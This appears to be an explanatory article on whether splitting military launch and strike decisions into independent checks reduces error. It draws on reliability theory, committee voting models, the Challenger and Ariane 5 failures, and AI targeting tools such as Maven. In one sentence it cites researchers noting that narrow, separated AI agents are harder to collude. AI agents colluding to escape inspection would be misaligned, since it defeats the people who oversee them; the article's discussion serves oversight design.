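# Splitting a High-Stakes Military Decision into Independent Checks: When It Reduces Error and How It Fails

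## What it means to split a launch or strike decision into checks

Armed forces seldom base the decision to fire a weapon on one judgement. A launch or strike moves through a command chain, the sequence of people and systems that propose, review, approve and carry out a military action. Within the chain, each single-purpose check is a separate reviewer or subsystem that answers one narrow question, such as whether the object on the screen is a tank or whether civilians live next door. The action goes ahead only if the answers combine in a set way. This design is meant to make mistakes rarer than if one officer or program decided everything. AI systems now do some of the checking.

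### A launch decision in miniature

The Launch Interceptor Program, a specification that researchers use to test software methods, has this design on a small scale. It began as a simple anti-missile problem at an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* printed it in full in 1986. The program takes in 2 to 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and must make a single decision about whether to unlock an interceptor missile's launch button, which starts out locked.

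First the program tests the echoes against 15 yes-or-no geometrical conditions. Condition 1 is true if two consecutive echoes are farther apart than a set length, and condition 2 is true if three consecutive echoes cannot fit inside a circle of a set radius. Others concern the angle that three echoes form, the area of the triangle between them, or whether an echo lies to the left of an earlier one. The limits, such as the length and the radius, are inputs that can change from one decision to the next.

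The program then combines the conditions in pairs. A 15-by-15 matrix, also an input, holds a connector for each pair: AND, OR or "not used". An AND pair is true only if both conditions are true, and an OR pair if at least one is. A "not used" pair always counts as true, so it can never block a launch. The program writes these results into a second matrix and reduces each row to a single value. A row is true if all its entries are true or if the row's switch is off. The program unlocks the button only if all 15 rows are true.

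Three conditions are enough to follow the process by hand. Distance is condition 1 with a limit of 4 units. Area is condition 4 (three consecutive echoes form a triangle larger than a set area) with a limit of 10 square units. Leftward is condition 6 (an echo lies to the left of the one just before it). In this example, the radar returns echoes at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 0). Consecutive echoes are 5 units apart, so Distance is true. The triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 4, which gives an area of 12, so Area is true. Each echo lies to the right of the one before it, so Leftward is false. The connector is AND for Distance and Area, OR for Distance and Leftward, and AND for Area and Leftward, and every switch is on.

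| Row | Entries in the row | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance AND Area: true; Distance OR Leftward: true | true |
| Area | Distance AND Area: true; Area AND Leftward: false | false |
| Leftward | Distance OR Leftward: true; Area AND Leftward: false | false |

Two results are false, so the button stays locked. Changing the last connector from AND to OR makes every entry true, and the program then launches on the same radar data. The switches have less effect than one might expect. Turning off the Leftward row makes that row true, but the failed pair is also in the Area row and still blocks the launch. The final rule, that all results must be true, therefore reveals little about how strict the program is, because much depends on the connectors someone chooses.

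### Two kinds of error, and ways to combine answers

A false approval occurs when the checks allow a wrong action, such as firing an interceptor at an airliner. A false refusal occurs when they block a right action, such as intercepting an incoming missile.

In a series arrangement, every check must approve the action. The last stage of the Launch Interceptor Program works this way. In a parallel arrangement, approval from any one check is enough, as when an OR connector joins two checks. With a majority vote, several checks answer the same question and the system uses the most common answer.

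The way checks are combined affects how often they approve a wrong action and how often they refuse a right one. Suppose each check wrongly approves 1 in 100 wrong actions and wrongly refuses 1 in 100 right ones, and the checks err independently. Two checks of the same question in series, where both must approve, will let through 1 in 10,000 wrong actions but block about 2 in 100 right ones. In parallel, where either can approve, they will let through about 2 in 100 wrong actions but block only 1 in 10,000 right ones. Three checks with a majority vote will err about 3 times in 10,000 in either direction.

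The best arrangement depends on how much harm a refusal would do. Knight and Leveson describe a signalling system that Swedish State Railways used around Gothenburg, in which two separately written programs did the same job and the lights turned red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps. If they differed by enough, the system disconnected, and backup procedures still allowed a safe landing. Both designs rely on a safe state to fall back on. Refusing a planned strike on a warehouse is often safe, since the warehouse will probably be there tomorrow, but refusing to launch an interceptor while a warhead is falling is not.

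The calculations above assume that checks fail independently, meaning that an error in one check doesn't change the probability of an error in another. Correlated errors fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. One source of correlation is a common-cause failure, a single fault or event that defeats several checks at once. Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

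The same thing can happen while every check works as its designers intended. In the three-condition example, suppose a harmless object produces echoes at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), so that Distance, Area and Leftward are all false. A spurious fourth echo then appears at (−5, 30). It lies about 31 units from the echo before it, forms a triangle of 15 square units with the previous two, and lies to their left. All three conditions become true, and the program launches however the connectors and switches are set. Each calculation is correct, so a second and third version of the program, written by different people, would agree with the first.

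### Redundancy and division of labour

Checks are redundant when two or more of them answer the same question, so that one can catch another's error, and they are a division of labour when they answer different questions. Both arrangements can appear on an organisation chart as a row of reviewers who must all sign, but they protect against mistakes in different ways.

Suppose every pair of conditions is joined with AND, and the earlier track, which satisfied Distance and Area and failed only Leftward, comes from an aircraft that nobody should shoot down. If a bug makes the program report Leftward as true, the interceptor launches. Distance and Area don't prevent the launch, even though the program evaluates them correctly, because the track satisfies both. Adding twelve more conditions wouldn't prevent it either if the track satisfied those too.

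When a wrong action breaks only one condition, only the check on that condition can catch it. On the figures used above, the chance of a false approval is then 1 in 100, whether the program has three different checks or fifteen. A second check of Leftward, in series with the first, would lower it to 1 in 10,000 if the two failed independently. A division of labour works better against actions that are wrong in several respects. For example, two different checks could each catch a strike on a misidentified building that would also kill too many bystanders. The protection therefore depends on how mistakes arise in practice, and can't be judged by counting the checks.

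The fifteen conditions are also less separate than their number suggests. Conditions 1, 8 and 13 all compare distances with the same length limit, using echoes at different spacings. Conditions 2, 9 and 14 share a radius, and 4, 11 and 15 share an area. The fifteen fall into seven groups according to the geometry they test. A wrongly entered radius can upset all three conditions that use it, even though none of them checks another's result. A designer who counts the conditions as fifteen safeguards therefore wrongly assumes both that they fail independently and that they back each other up.

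Redundancy comes from building the whole program more than once. Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the program, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Both studies tested whether separately written versions fail on the same inputs.

Dividing the labour still makes sense because a lawyer and an image analyst have different skills, and because a narrow task is easier to test. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) argue that the better defined a military AI tool's scope is, the easier it is to ensure that the tool works within it. One of their examples is software that uses an image to work out which areas an observer, such as a sniper, can see. They worry more about all-purpose assistants, because operators will tend to use them for tasks they haven't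 been tested on.

Testing each part does not show how the whole system behaves, however. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system in which one AI subagent models supplies, another models strike options and a third models intelligence collection, while a coordinating program merges their outputs into a plan. Outputs that are valid individually may conflict once merged. The scenario is an illustration, but the Launch Interceptor Program has the same problem. Even if it evaluates every condition correctly, its launch decision can be wrong if the connectors between the conditions are wrong.

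### A strike chain, step by step

Real strike chains are mostly a division of labour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the steps in the American version. These steps can overlap, and forces compress them for targets that turn up during an operation.

A planned strike starts with a nomination. Analysts open an electronic folder on a possible target, collect intelligence on what it is and what it does for the enemy, and add it to a list of candidates once the folder meets a set standard. Intelligence agencies may then check whether the military has characterised the target correctly, a step the doctrine calls vetting. The commander requests vetting for targets with a high risk of error or a possible civilian use. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies. The commander keeps the authority to strike even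 if the agencies' reply is unfavourable.

A board or similar body next checks whether the candidate target complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Certified personnel estimate how much civilian harm each type of weapon under consideration would cause, and the commander uses that estimate to judge whether the harm would be out of proportion to the military gain. Military lawyers advise throughout. Finally, the commander approves a ranked list of targets and assigns forces to them. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the limits for that theatre of war, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

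This chain is only partly a series arrangement as defined above. The validating body and the commander can stop a strike, but the vetting agencies and the lawyers only advise. If the estimate of civilian harm is high, the decision goes to someone more senior, who may still approve the strike.

The steps also depend on one another. A specialist who estimates the harm from bombing a barracks and a lawyer who reviews the estimate both assume that the building is a barracks. If it is a clinic, both can do their work correctly and still let the strike proceed. Vetting is the only step devoted to rechecking what the target is, which makes it the clearest case of redundancy in the chain, but it is optional and advisory.

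### Where AI enters the chain

AI does most of its reported work near the start of a strike decision. The main American system is Maven Smart System, targeting software from the company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone imagery with a yellow box, and human analysts review the labels. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can then search thousands of these detections for patterns over time. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how users can also have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.

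The analyst who reviews a label and the model that produced it are redundant checks on identity, but the analyst sees the model's answer first, so their errors may well be correlated and the model's own reliability matters a good deal. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for human analysts. CSIS describes large improvements in the system since 2024 but gives no comparable accuracy figure.

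CSIS reports that Maven shows users the locations of civilian populations on the same screen as the targets and the available forces. This gives people data for estimating civilian harm, but they still make the judgement themselves.

AI's role in legal review is less clear. In a May 2026 statement to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), said that AI agents on the department's general-purpose platform were giving staff real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the Pentagon as reportedly using AI to evaluate whether its targeting in Iran was legal. Neither account describes an AI system with the power to stop a strike, so AI seems to have an advisory role at this step, much like the lawyers.

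When a strike needs approval, an algorithm in Maven ranks the aircraft and weapons that could carry it out. The user compares them by time, distance and fuel, and gives the order through the same interface. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The Department of War says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Some lawmakers also want rules for the earlier steps. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

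All this has made the chain much faster. Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks, and with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before Maven. Spread evenly, that is one target every 86 seconds. Many teams worked at once, so no single reviewer faced that pace, but the figure gives some idea of the load on the human checks. A strike from that period on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, is still under investigation.

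The public record is incomplete. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that the Pentagon had not publicly outlined all its uses of commercial AI models. Other countries disclose less, although Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) records Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI.

If the same model helps to find patterns, rank targets and propose a course of action, a flaw in it can affect several steps, even when a different officer is in charge of each step and has a different question to answer. Until 2026, Maven's language-model functions ran on a single company's model, Anthropic's Claude. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and never would be again. Just Security reports a sworn declaration that a government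 version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war.

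## The case for many checks when failures are unrelated

If several checks fail independently, the chance that they all miss a wrong action is the product of each one's chance of missing it. Engineers worked out this argument in the 1950s for vacuum tubes and relays. Political scientists later applied it to government agencies, and computer scientists applied it to software. In 2025, a group of AI researchers used it to get language models through more than a million steps without a mistake. The argument holds even if no single check is very good, as long as the checks fail independently and their answers are combined by a suitable rule.

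### Three mediocre checks

Three redundant checks that fail independently might each approve 10% of wrong actions and refuse 10% of right ones. In series, where all three must approve, a wrong action gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A right action gets all three approvals with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the system refuses 27.1% of right actions. In parallel, where one approval is enough, the system approves 27.1% of wrong actions and refuses 0.1% of right ones. A majority vote is wrong when at least two checks err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%, for both wrong and right actions.

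| Arrangement | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% |
| Three in series | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three in parallel | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The series arrangement cuts false approvals to a hundredth of a single check's rate, but it nearly triples false refusals. Only the majority vote lowers both. With five checks of the same quality and at least three approvals required, both error rates fall to 0.86%.

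### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Computers in 1952 contained thousands of vacuum tubes, each of which could misfire. To reduce the resulting errors, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to three identical machines and accepting the majority output (*Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, 1952). If each machine errs independently with probability η, the majority errs with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is 2.8% when η is 10%.

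The component that counts the votes can also fail. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this problem to the old question "Who will watch the watchman". If each of three machines errs with probability η and the vote-counter errs with probability ε, the total error is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When the machines and the counter are each wrong 10% of the time, the total is 12.2%, which is worse than using one machine and no vote. With the same machines and a counter that is wrong 1% of the time, the total is 3.7%. Von Neumann also found that when votes follow one another through a long calculation, the method works only if each counter fails less than one time in six. Above that rate, the reliability of the output approaches that of a coin toss. In a strike chain, the program or staff officer who merges the reviewers' answers acts as the counter and has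 to be more reliable than the reviewers.

Von Neumann's other design carries each signal on a bundle of wires, so it doesn't need a single final counter. If at least 93% of the wires are live, the signal means yes. If at most 7% are live, it means no, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, extra circuits take many small majority votes among the wires to push the bundle back towards a clear yes or no. If the components fail once in 200 uses, an operation malfunctions about 3% of the time with 1,000 wires to a bundle, and about twice in 10 billion operations with 10,000 wires.

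Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 wires in place of each single wire to run for eight hours between errors, and he judged the method impractical with the components of the day. But he had shown that, in principle, a machine can be made as reliable as its builder likes if its parts fail independently and at a rate below a certain threshold.

Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, reached a similar conclusion for relays, the electrically operated switches in telephone exchanges. A relay can close when it should stay open, like a false approval, or stay open when it should close, like a false refusal. The wiring combines the answers, so no separate counter is necessary. For example, an engineer can wire two relays in series and connect an identical pair in parallel with them. If each relay makes each kind of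 error 10% of the time, the group of four closes wrongly 2.0% of the time and fails to close 3.6% of the time. Moore and Shannon showed that enough relays, properly wired, make a circuit as reliable as anyone wants.

These results depend on keeping the failures unrelated. Von Neumann's design therefore scrambles the order of the wires between stages, so that wires from the same component don't feed into the same vote at the next stage. He warned that without the scrambling, mistakes could build up instead of cancelling out. He also called it "unrealistic" to assume, as his calculations did, that a component always fails with the same probability. The real probability might depend on the input, the component's past behavior, or conditions around it.

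### From circuits to agencies and programs

Redundancy soon became ordinary engineering. *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs*, a 1961 Bell Labs paper, justified it on the grounds that perfecting every block of equipment may cost more than adding spare ones. In 1962, Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed computers built from triplicate modules with a voting circuit, where a module could be anything from an adder to a complete machine. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes redundancy as a "design paradigm" that regulators use to assess the safety of complex technical systems of every kind.

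The political scientist Martin Landau brought the argument into public administration in 1969 in his article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". Against reformers who regarded overlapping agencies as waste, he argued that an organisation without duplication fails whenever one of its parts does, and that each added channel reduces the chance of failure multiplicatively while adding only its own cost. He saw the American constitution, with its two legislative chambers and separated powers, as a redundant design. The same reasoning would defend the optional vetting step in the American strike chain because it repeats work that the command's analysts have already done, even though an auditor might object to the repetition.

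Voting among three copies of one program doesn't catch its bugs, because every copy has the same ones. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system compares or votes on their results. They expected that programmers who worked apart would seldom make the same mistake. If so, software would gain the protection that von Neumann had found for hardware. Knight and Leveson's experiment tested whether programmers make mistakes independently.

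### Why make each check narrow?

Multiplying failure probabilities works as well for broad checks as for narrow ones, so it is not a reason to prefer single-purpose checks. The most basic reason to prefer them is that a designer can define the right answer in advance. This is possible for "Is this building on the no-strike list?" but not for "Should we strike this building?" Once the right answer is defined, a tester can collect examples and count mistakes.

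The greatest potential advantage of using several independent checks is that they need far less testing. A tester who sees no errors in 300 trials can be about 95% confident that a check errs less than 1% of the time. Showing in the same way that a whole system lets through fewer than one wrong action in a million would take about 3 million trials. Few armed forces could stage that many realistic trials of a launch decision. Three redundant checks in series, each tested 300 times on wrong actions, reach one in a million on paper after only 900 trials. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the checks fail independently, which testing each check separately does not confirm.

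Narrow checks are also easier to audit. After a mistaken strike, an investigator can look up which question got the wrong answer instead of trying to reconstruct one large judgement. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI agents. An agent that sees only one small step has less opportunity to do harm and is easier for its developers to isolate and inspect. If several separate agents work on each step, it is also harder for them to collude. Small models are good enough for most such steps, and Meyerson and colleagues expect them to carry fewer risks than powerful ones.

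Narrow checks have a drawback that the table above doesn't show. Suppose a launch requires 15 different conditions to hold, as a strict version of the Launch Interceptor Program would, and the check on each condition wrongly refuses 1% of right actions. All 15 checks approve a right action with probability 0.99 to the power 15, which is 86%, so the system stops 14% of right launches. It refuses right actions 14 times as often as a single check would, but protects no better than one check against a wrong action that breaks a single condition.

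The remedy, on this view, is to combine the two designs by splitting the decision into narrow questions and using several independent checks for each. If three checks test each of the 15 conditions and the majority decides, the result for each condition is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The system then stops 0.45% of right launches and passes 0.03% of the wrong ones that break a single condition. This takes 45 checks, and the failures of the three checks for each condition must be independent.

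### How many approvals to require

A designer with a fixed number of checks still has to decide how many must approve. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this choice for firms that accept or reject investment projects. They compared a hierarchy, in which two reviewers must both approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which approval from either is enough. The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so neither structure is better in general.

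Their later paper covers everything between those extremes. In the model of Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, n reviewers each vote yes or no, and a project goes ahead if at least k of them approve. If each reviewer approves a given kind of project with probability p, the committee approves it with probability

h = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

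where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. Using the formula once with the approval rate for good projects and once with the rate for bad ones gives both errors. Raising k always reduces false approvals and always increases false refusals.

The best k depends on a ratio that Sah and Stiglitz call β. It is the share of bad projects times the loss from each, divided by the share of good projects times the gain from each. When β is 1 and reviewers are equally prone to both errors, a simple majority is best. For three checks that are each wrong 10% of the time, their conditions make a majority vote best when β is between 1/9 and 9. Above 9, all three checks should have to approve, and below 1/9, one approval should be enough.

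Two invented cases show how much the number of approvals a military decision needs can vary. If 1 in 10 proposed strikes is wrong, and a wrong strike does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, β is about 11 and the strike should need all three approvals. If half of the tracks on a radar screen are real warheads, and stopping one does 20 times as much good as firing at nothing does harm, β is 0.05 and any one check should be able to release the interceptor. The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate, because a commander would need to know what fraction of proposed strikes are wrong and would have to put a mistaken killing and a missed target on the same scale.

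Adding reviewers to a committee without raising the number of approvals required can make false approvals more likely. If a command that requires approval from all three of its reviewers adds two more but still requires only three approvals, false approvals rise from 0.1% to 0.86%, because any three of the five reviewers can now approve a wrong action. Sah and Stiglitz show that the number of approvals required, k, should rise with the size of the committee, though by less than the number of members added. When both kinds of error are equally likely, k should rise by about one for every two new members.

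Reviews also take time and staff. A hierarchy of three and a committee of three that must be unanimous accept exactly the same actions, but in the hierarchy each reviewer sees only what the previous one has passed. With the 10% checks, a wrong action takes 1.11 reviews on average in the hierarchy and 3 in the committee. The committee's members can work simultaneously, which matters more than saving reviews when a missile is in flight. According to Sah and Stiglitz, if reviews used no resources, an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions by adding reviewers. That follows only if errors are independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that with correlated errors, some error remains wherever the committee sets its threshold. The model also assumes that people judge as carefully in a group as they would alone.

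### The Challenger launch

Landau's argument concerned failure in general. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended it to both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. For NASA, a false approval means launching an unsafe shuttle, and a false refusal means delaying a safe one. Heimann later compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, which can make the same two mistakes with a new medicine.

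Shuttle launches needed approval at several levels, so the process was much like a series arrangement. The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying because the rubber seals in the boosters might not work in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The senior officials who made the final decision didn't know about the objection. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

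Heimann's distinction between two errors, refusing a safe launch and approving an unsafe one, helps explain how an agency comes to loosen its checks. Every false refusal is visible because it disrupts a published schedule, but a weakness in the checks can stay hidden through many successful flights. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA had cut its safety and quality-assurance staff in the years before it. Restoring such staff puts checks back in series, which is expected to cause more delays.

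The accident is weaker evidence for simply adding levels of approval. The officials above Thiokol saw its approval but not the engineers' objection, so they weren't independent checks on the seals. Another official at the top would have helped only by examining the seals or hearing from someone who had.

### Always and never

The trade-off is most severe with nuclear weapons. Governments that have them want them always to work when a legitimate leader gives the order, and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Adding locks and requiring more people to consent makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also gives a valid order more ways to fail.

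The two-person rule serves the "never" half. The American version requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must be able to recognise if the other does something incorrect or forbidden. In the underground capsules that control Minuteman missiles, two officers check that a launch order is authentic and then turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. These are two checks of the same question, arranged in series. If one officer in 1,000 would launch without authority, and officers failed independently, one pair in a million would do so.

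A two-officer crew is also easier to stop from launching, because either officer can block a valid order. Having extra crews compensates for this. Five crews share control of a squadron of missiles, and the votes of any two are enough to launch, according to the former launch officer Bruce Blair. A launch could still go ahead if three crews refused or were destroyed. The system therefore resembles Moore and Shannon's relays, with the officers in each crew in series and the crews in something closer to parallel.

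If all ten officers have the same error rates as the checks in the table and err independently, each crew of two accepts 1% of false orders and refuses 19% of valid ones. With two votes needed out of five, the squadron acts on 0.1% of false orders and fails to act on 0.55% of valid ones. The real error rates are presumably far lower, but a layered arrangement can reduce both errors at once, which neither a pure series nor a pure parallel arrangement of the same officers could do.

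All ten officers, however, check only whether the order is genuine. If a president orders a launch because of a false warning, the order is still genuine, and every crew that approves it has done its job correctly. Other safeguards, such as the American requirement that two different kinds of sensor confirm an attack, have to protect against false warnings.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues gave the most impressive demonstration of the independence argument with AI. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own account of the work. A single wrong move ruins the solution, so a language model that errs on 1% of moves will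 typically fail after about a hundred. In earlier tests, models working alone failed within a few hundred moves.

The researchers split the task as finely as they could, giving each AI agent a single move. An agent received the rules, a method for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next agent. The researchers withheld the earlier history because language models become less reliable as their input gets longer.

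Several agents answered each step separately, and the system kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes. If an agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the right answer wins the step with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The chance of finishing without a mistake is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. Suppose each agent errs once in 1,000 steps. Without voting, the chance of completing a million steps is practically zero. With a required lead of two votes it is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. Agents that are wrong 10% of the time would still complete the task about 98% of the time with a lead of eight, using an average of about ten votes per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the length of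 the task.

This depends on splitting the task into very small steps. If an agent made ten moves at once, two agents' answers would match only if all ten moves matched, so useful votes would become rare. The researchers calculated that the cost of running the agents grows exponentially with the number of moves given to each one.

Before counting votes, the system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) or in the wrong format, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, against roughly 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to raise the average error much, so the greater benefit of discarding was that it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such moves at most, but there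 were many more when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. The errors were therefore not fully independent before filtering, and the filter removed some of the correlation between them.

The system required a lead of three votes for each move and solved the puzzle without error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each move took at least three responses, or more than 3.1 million in all, and the first three rounds of voting accounted for nearly all the cost. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the other commercial models they considered, including reasoning models that made fewer mistakes per move, would have cost thousands of dollars more.

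One move needed 18 votes. In all the wrong answers that the researchers published for it, the agents read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so they mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. They then gave two different resulting positions, which split the wrong votes.

### What the puzzle leaves out

Every move in the experiment had one right answer, which the researchers knew. They could therefore measure a model's error rate on a sample of 10,000 moves before they started, and choose the model and the voting margin accordingly. They also supplied the method in the prompt, which told each agent to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution and left insight for later work. A legal adviser who asks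 whether a strike would do excessive harm has no such rule to follow, and there may never be an agreed answer to measure the advice against.

The agents also had complete and accurate information, since no disk was hidden and nobody was trying to deceive them about the disks' positions. They could take as long as they needed, because an extra round of voting cost a fraction of a cent and the disks stayed where they were. A crew with a few minutes to decide on an interceptor can't hold 18 rounds of voting.

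The voting rule also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested what happens when it isn't, using Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. Here too, they supplied the method and gave each agent one move. Most moves were easy, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time. With a required lead of three votes, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces and 96% with 16, but none with 15, because it kept getting particular moves wrong. More votes would not have helped these models, though newer ones may manage those moves.

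When p, the chance that a single vote is correct, is below one half, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Suppose an image model mistakes a certain kind of water tanker for a missile launcher 60% of the time. A system that queries it repeatedly will call the tanker a launcher 77% of the time if it waits for a lead of three votes, and 96% of the time if it waits for a lead of eight.

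## The case that checks fail together but still help

In the 1980s, reliability researchers found that separately built checks tend to err on the same cases. Multiplying the checks' error rates therefore makes a system look much safer than it is. Many of these researchers still recommended redundancy, because a second check usually catches some errors, though far fewer than independence would predict. On this view, a designer should aim for diversity, meaning deliberate differences in design, data, method or maker, and measure how much protection it gives.

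### Two copies of one mistake

The least useful second check is an exact copy of the first. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two units that tracked its motion so that one could take over if the other broke down, but both ran the same software. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units shut down. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 37 seconds after launch, at a cost of more than $370 million.

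The software came from the older Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose after lift-off, calculated a value that depended on horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. Ariane 5 flew faster horizontally early in its flight, so the value became too large to fit. The programmers had protected four of seven critical variables against this error but left this one unprotected because they assumed Ariane 4's flight path.

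The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any such error. That makes sense when a part has broken and a healthy spare can take over, but the spare was running the same code on the same flight, so it stopped too. The main computer then read a unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the booster nozzles as far as they would go. A military command that checked a photograph with two copies of the same image classifier would be exposed to the same kind of failure.

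Copies of a check can help if they receive different inputs or are in different internal states. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely synchronised machines. The system tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software, because many of them depended on a temporary condition present on only one machine. Similarly, running a classifier on a second photograph taken from another angle might catch some of its errors.

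### Why separate checks fail on the same cases

Having a different team write the second version avoids exact copying, but it doesn't make the failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this with a model in which some cases are harder than others. They imagined all the versions that programmers might write to a given specification. For each case x, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly picked version fails on x. No versions fail on a case with θ = 0, and half of them fail on a case with θ = 0.5.

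If two teams work without any contact, both versions fail on a particular case x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen case is the average of θ² over all the cases that come up in use, written E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between cases, is the average of the square minus the square of the average, or E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging this gives

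P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the figure we would expect if the versions failed independently. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Even separating the teams perfectly doesn't remove it, because when one version fails, the case is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

Suppose that 1% of wrong strikes look so convincing that each check has a 50% chance of approving them, and that no check approves the other 99%. One check approves 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of wrong strikes, or 1 in 200. If their errors were independent, two checks in series would approve 0.005², or 1 in 40,000. They actually approve 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or 1 in 400, which is 100 times as many.

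The second check still halves the number of false approvals, and a third would halve it again. The effective number of checks is the number of independent checks that would be equally reliable. For these two checks, it is about 1.13.

The same dependence makes false refusals slightly rarer. If 1% of right strikes look doubtful, and each check has a 50% chance of refusing those and no others, each check refuses 0.5% of right strikes. Two independent checks in series with that refusal rate would together refuse about 1%. These two refuse only 0.75%, because they often refuse the same doubtful strikes.

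Correlation of this kind does the most damage when checks are good. In the early tests described above, Maven failed to identify tanks 40% of the time, and 70% of the time in snow. Suppose two separately built models had those error rates and half of all images showed snow. Each would be wrong on 55% of images, so if their errors were fully independent, both would be wrong on 30.3%. If their errors were independent only within each weather condition, the figure would be 32.5%, which is only slightly higher. The gap is small because mediocre checks make mistakes on all kinds of cases, whereas good checks make nearly all of theirs on the same few hard ones. As Eckhardt and Lee pointed out, a low rate of joint errors is therefore no sign of independence.

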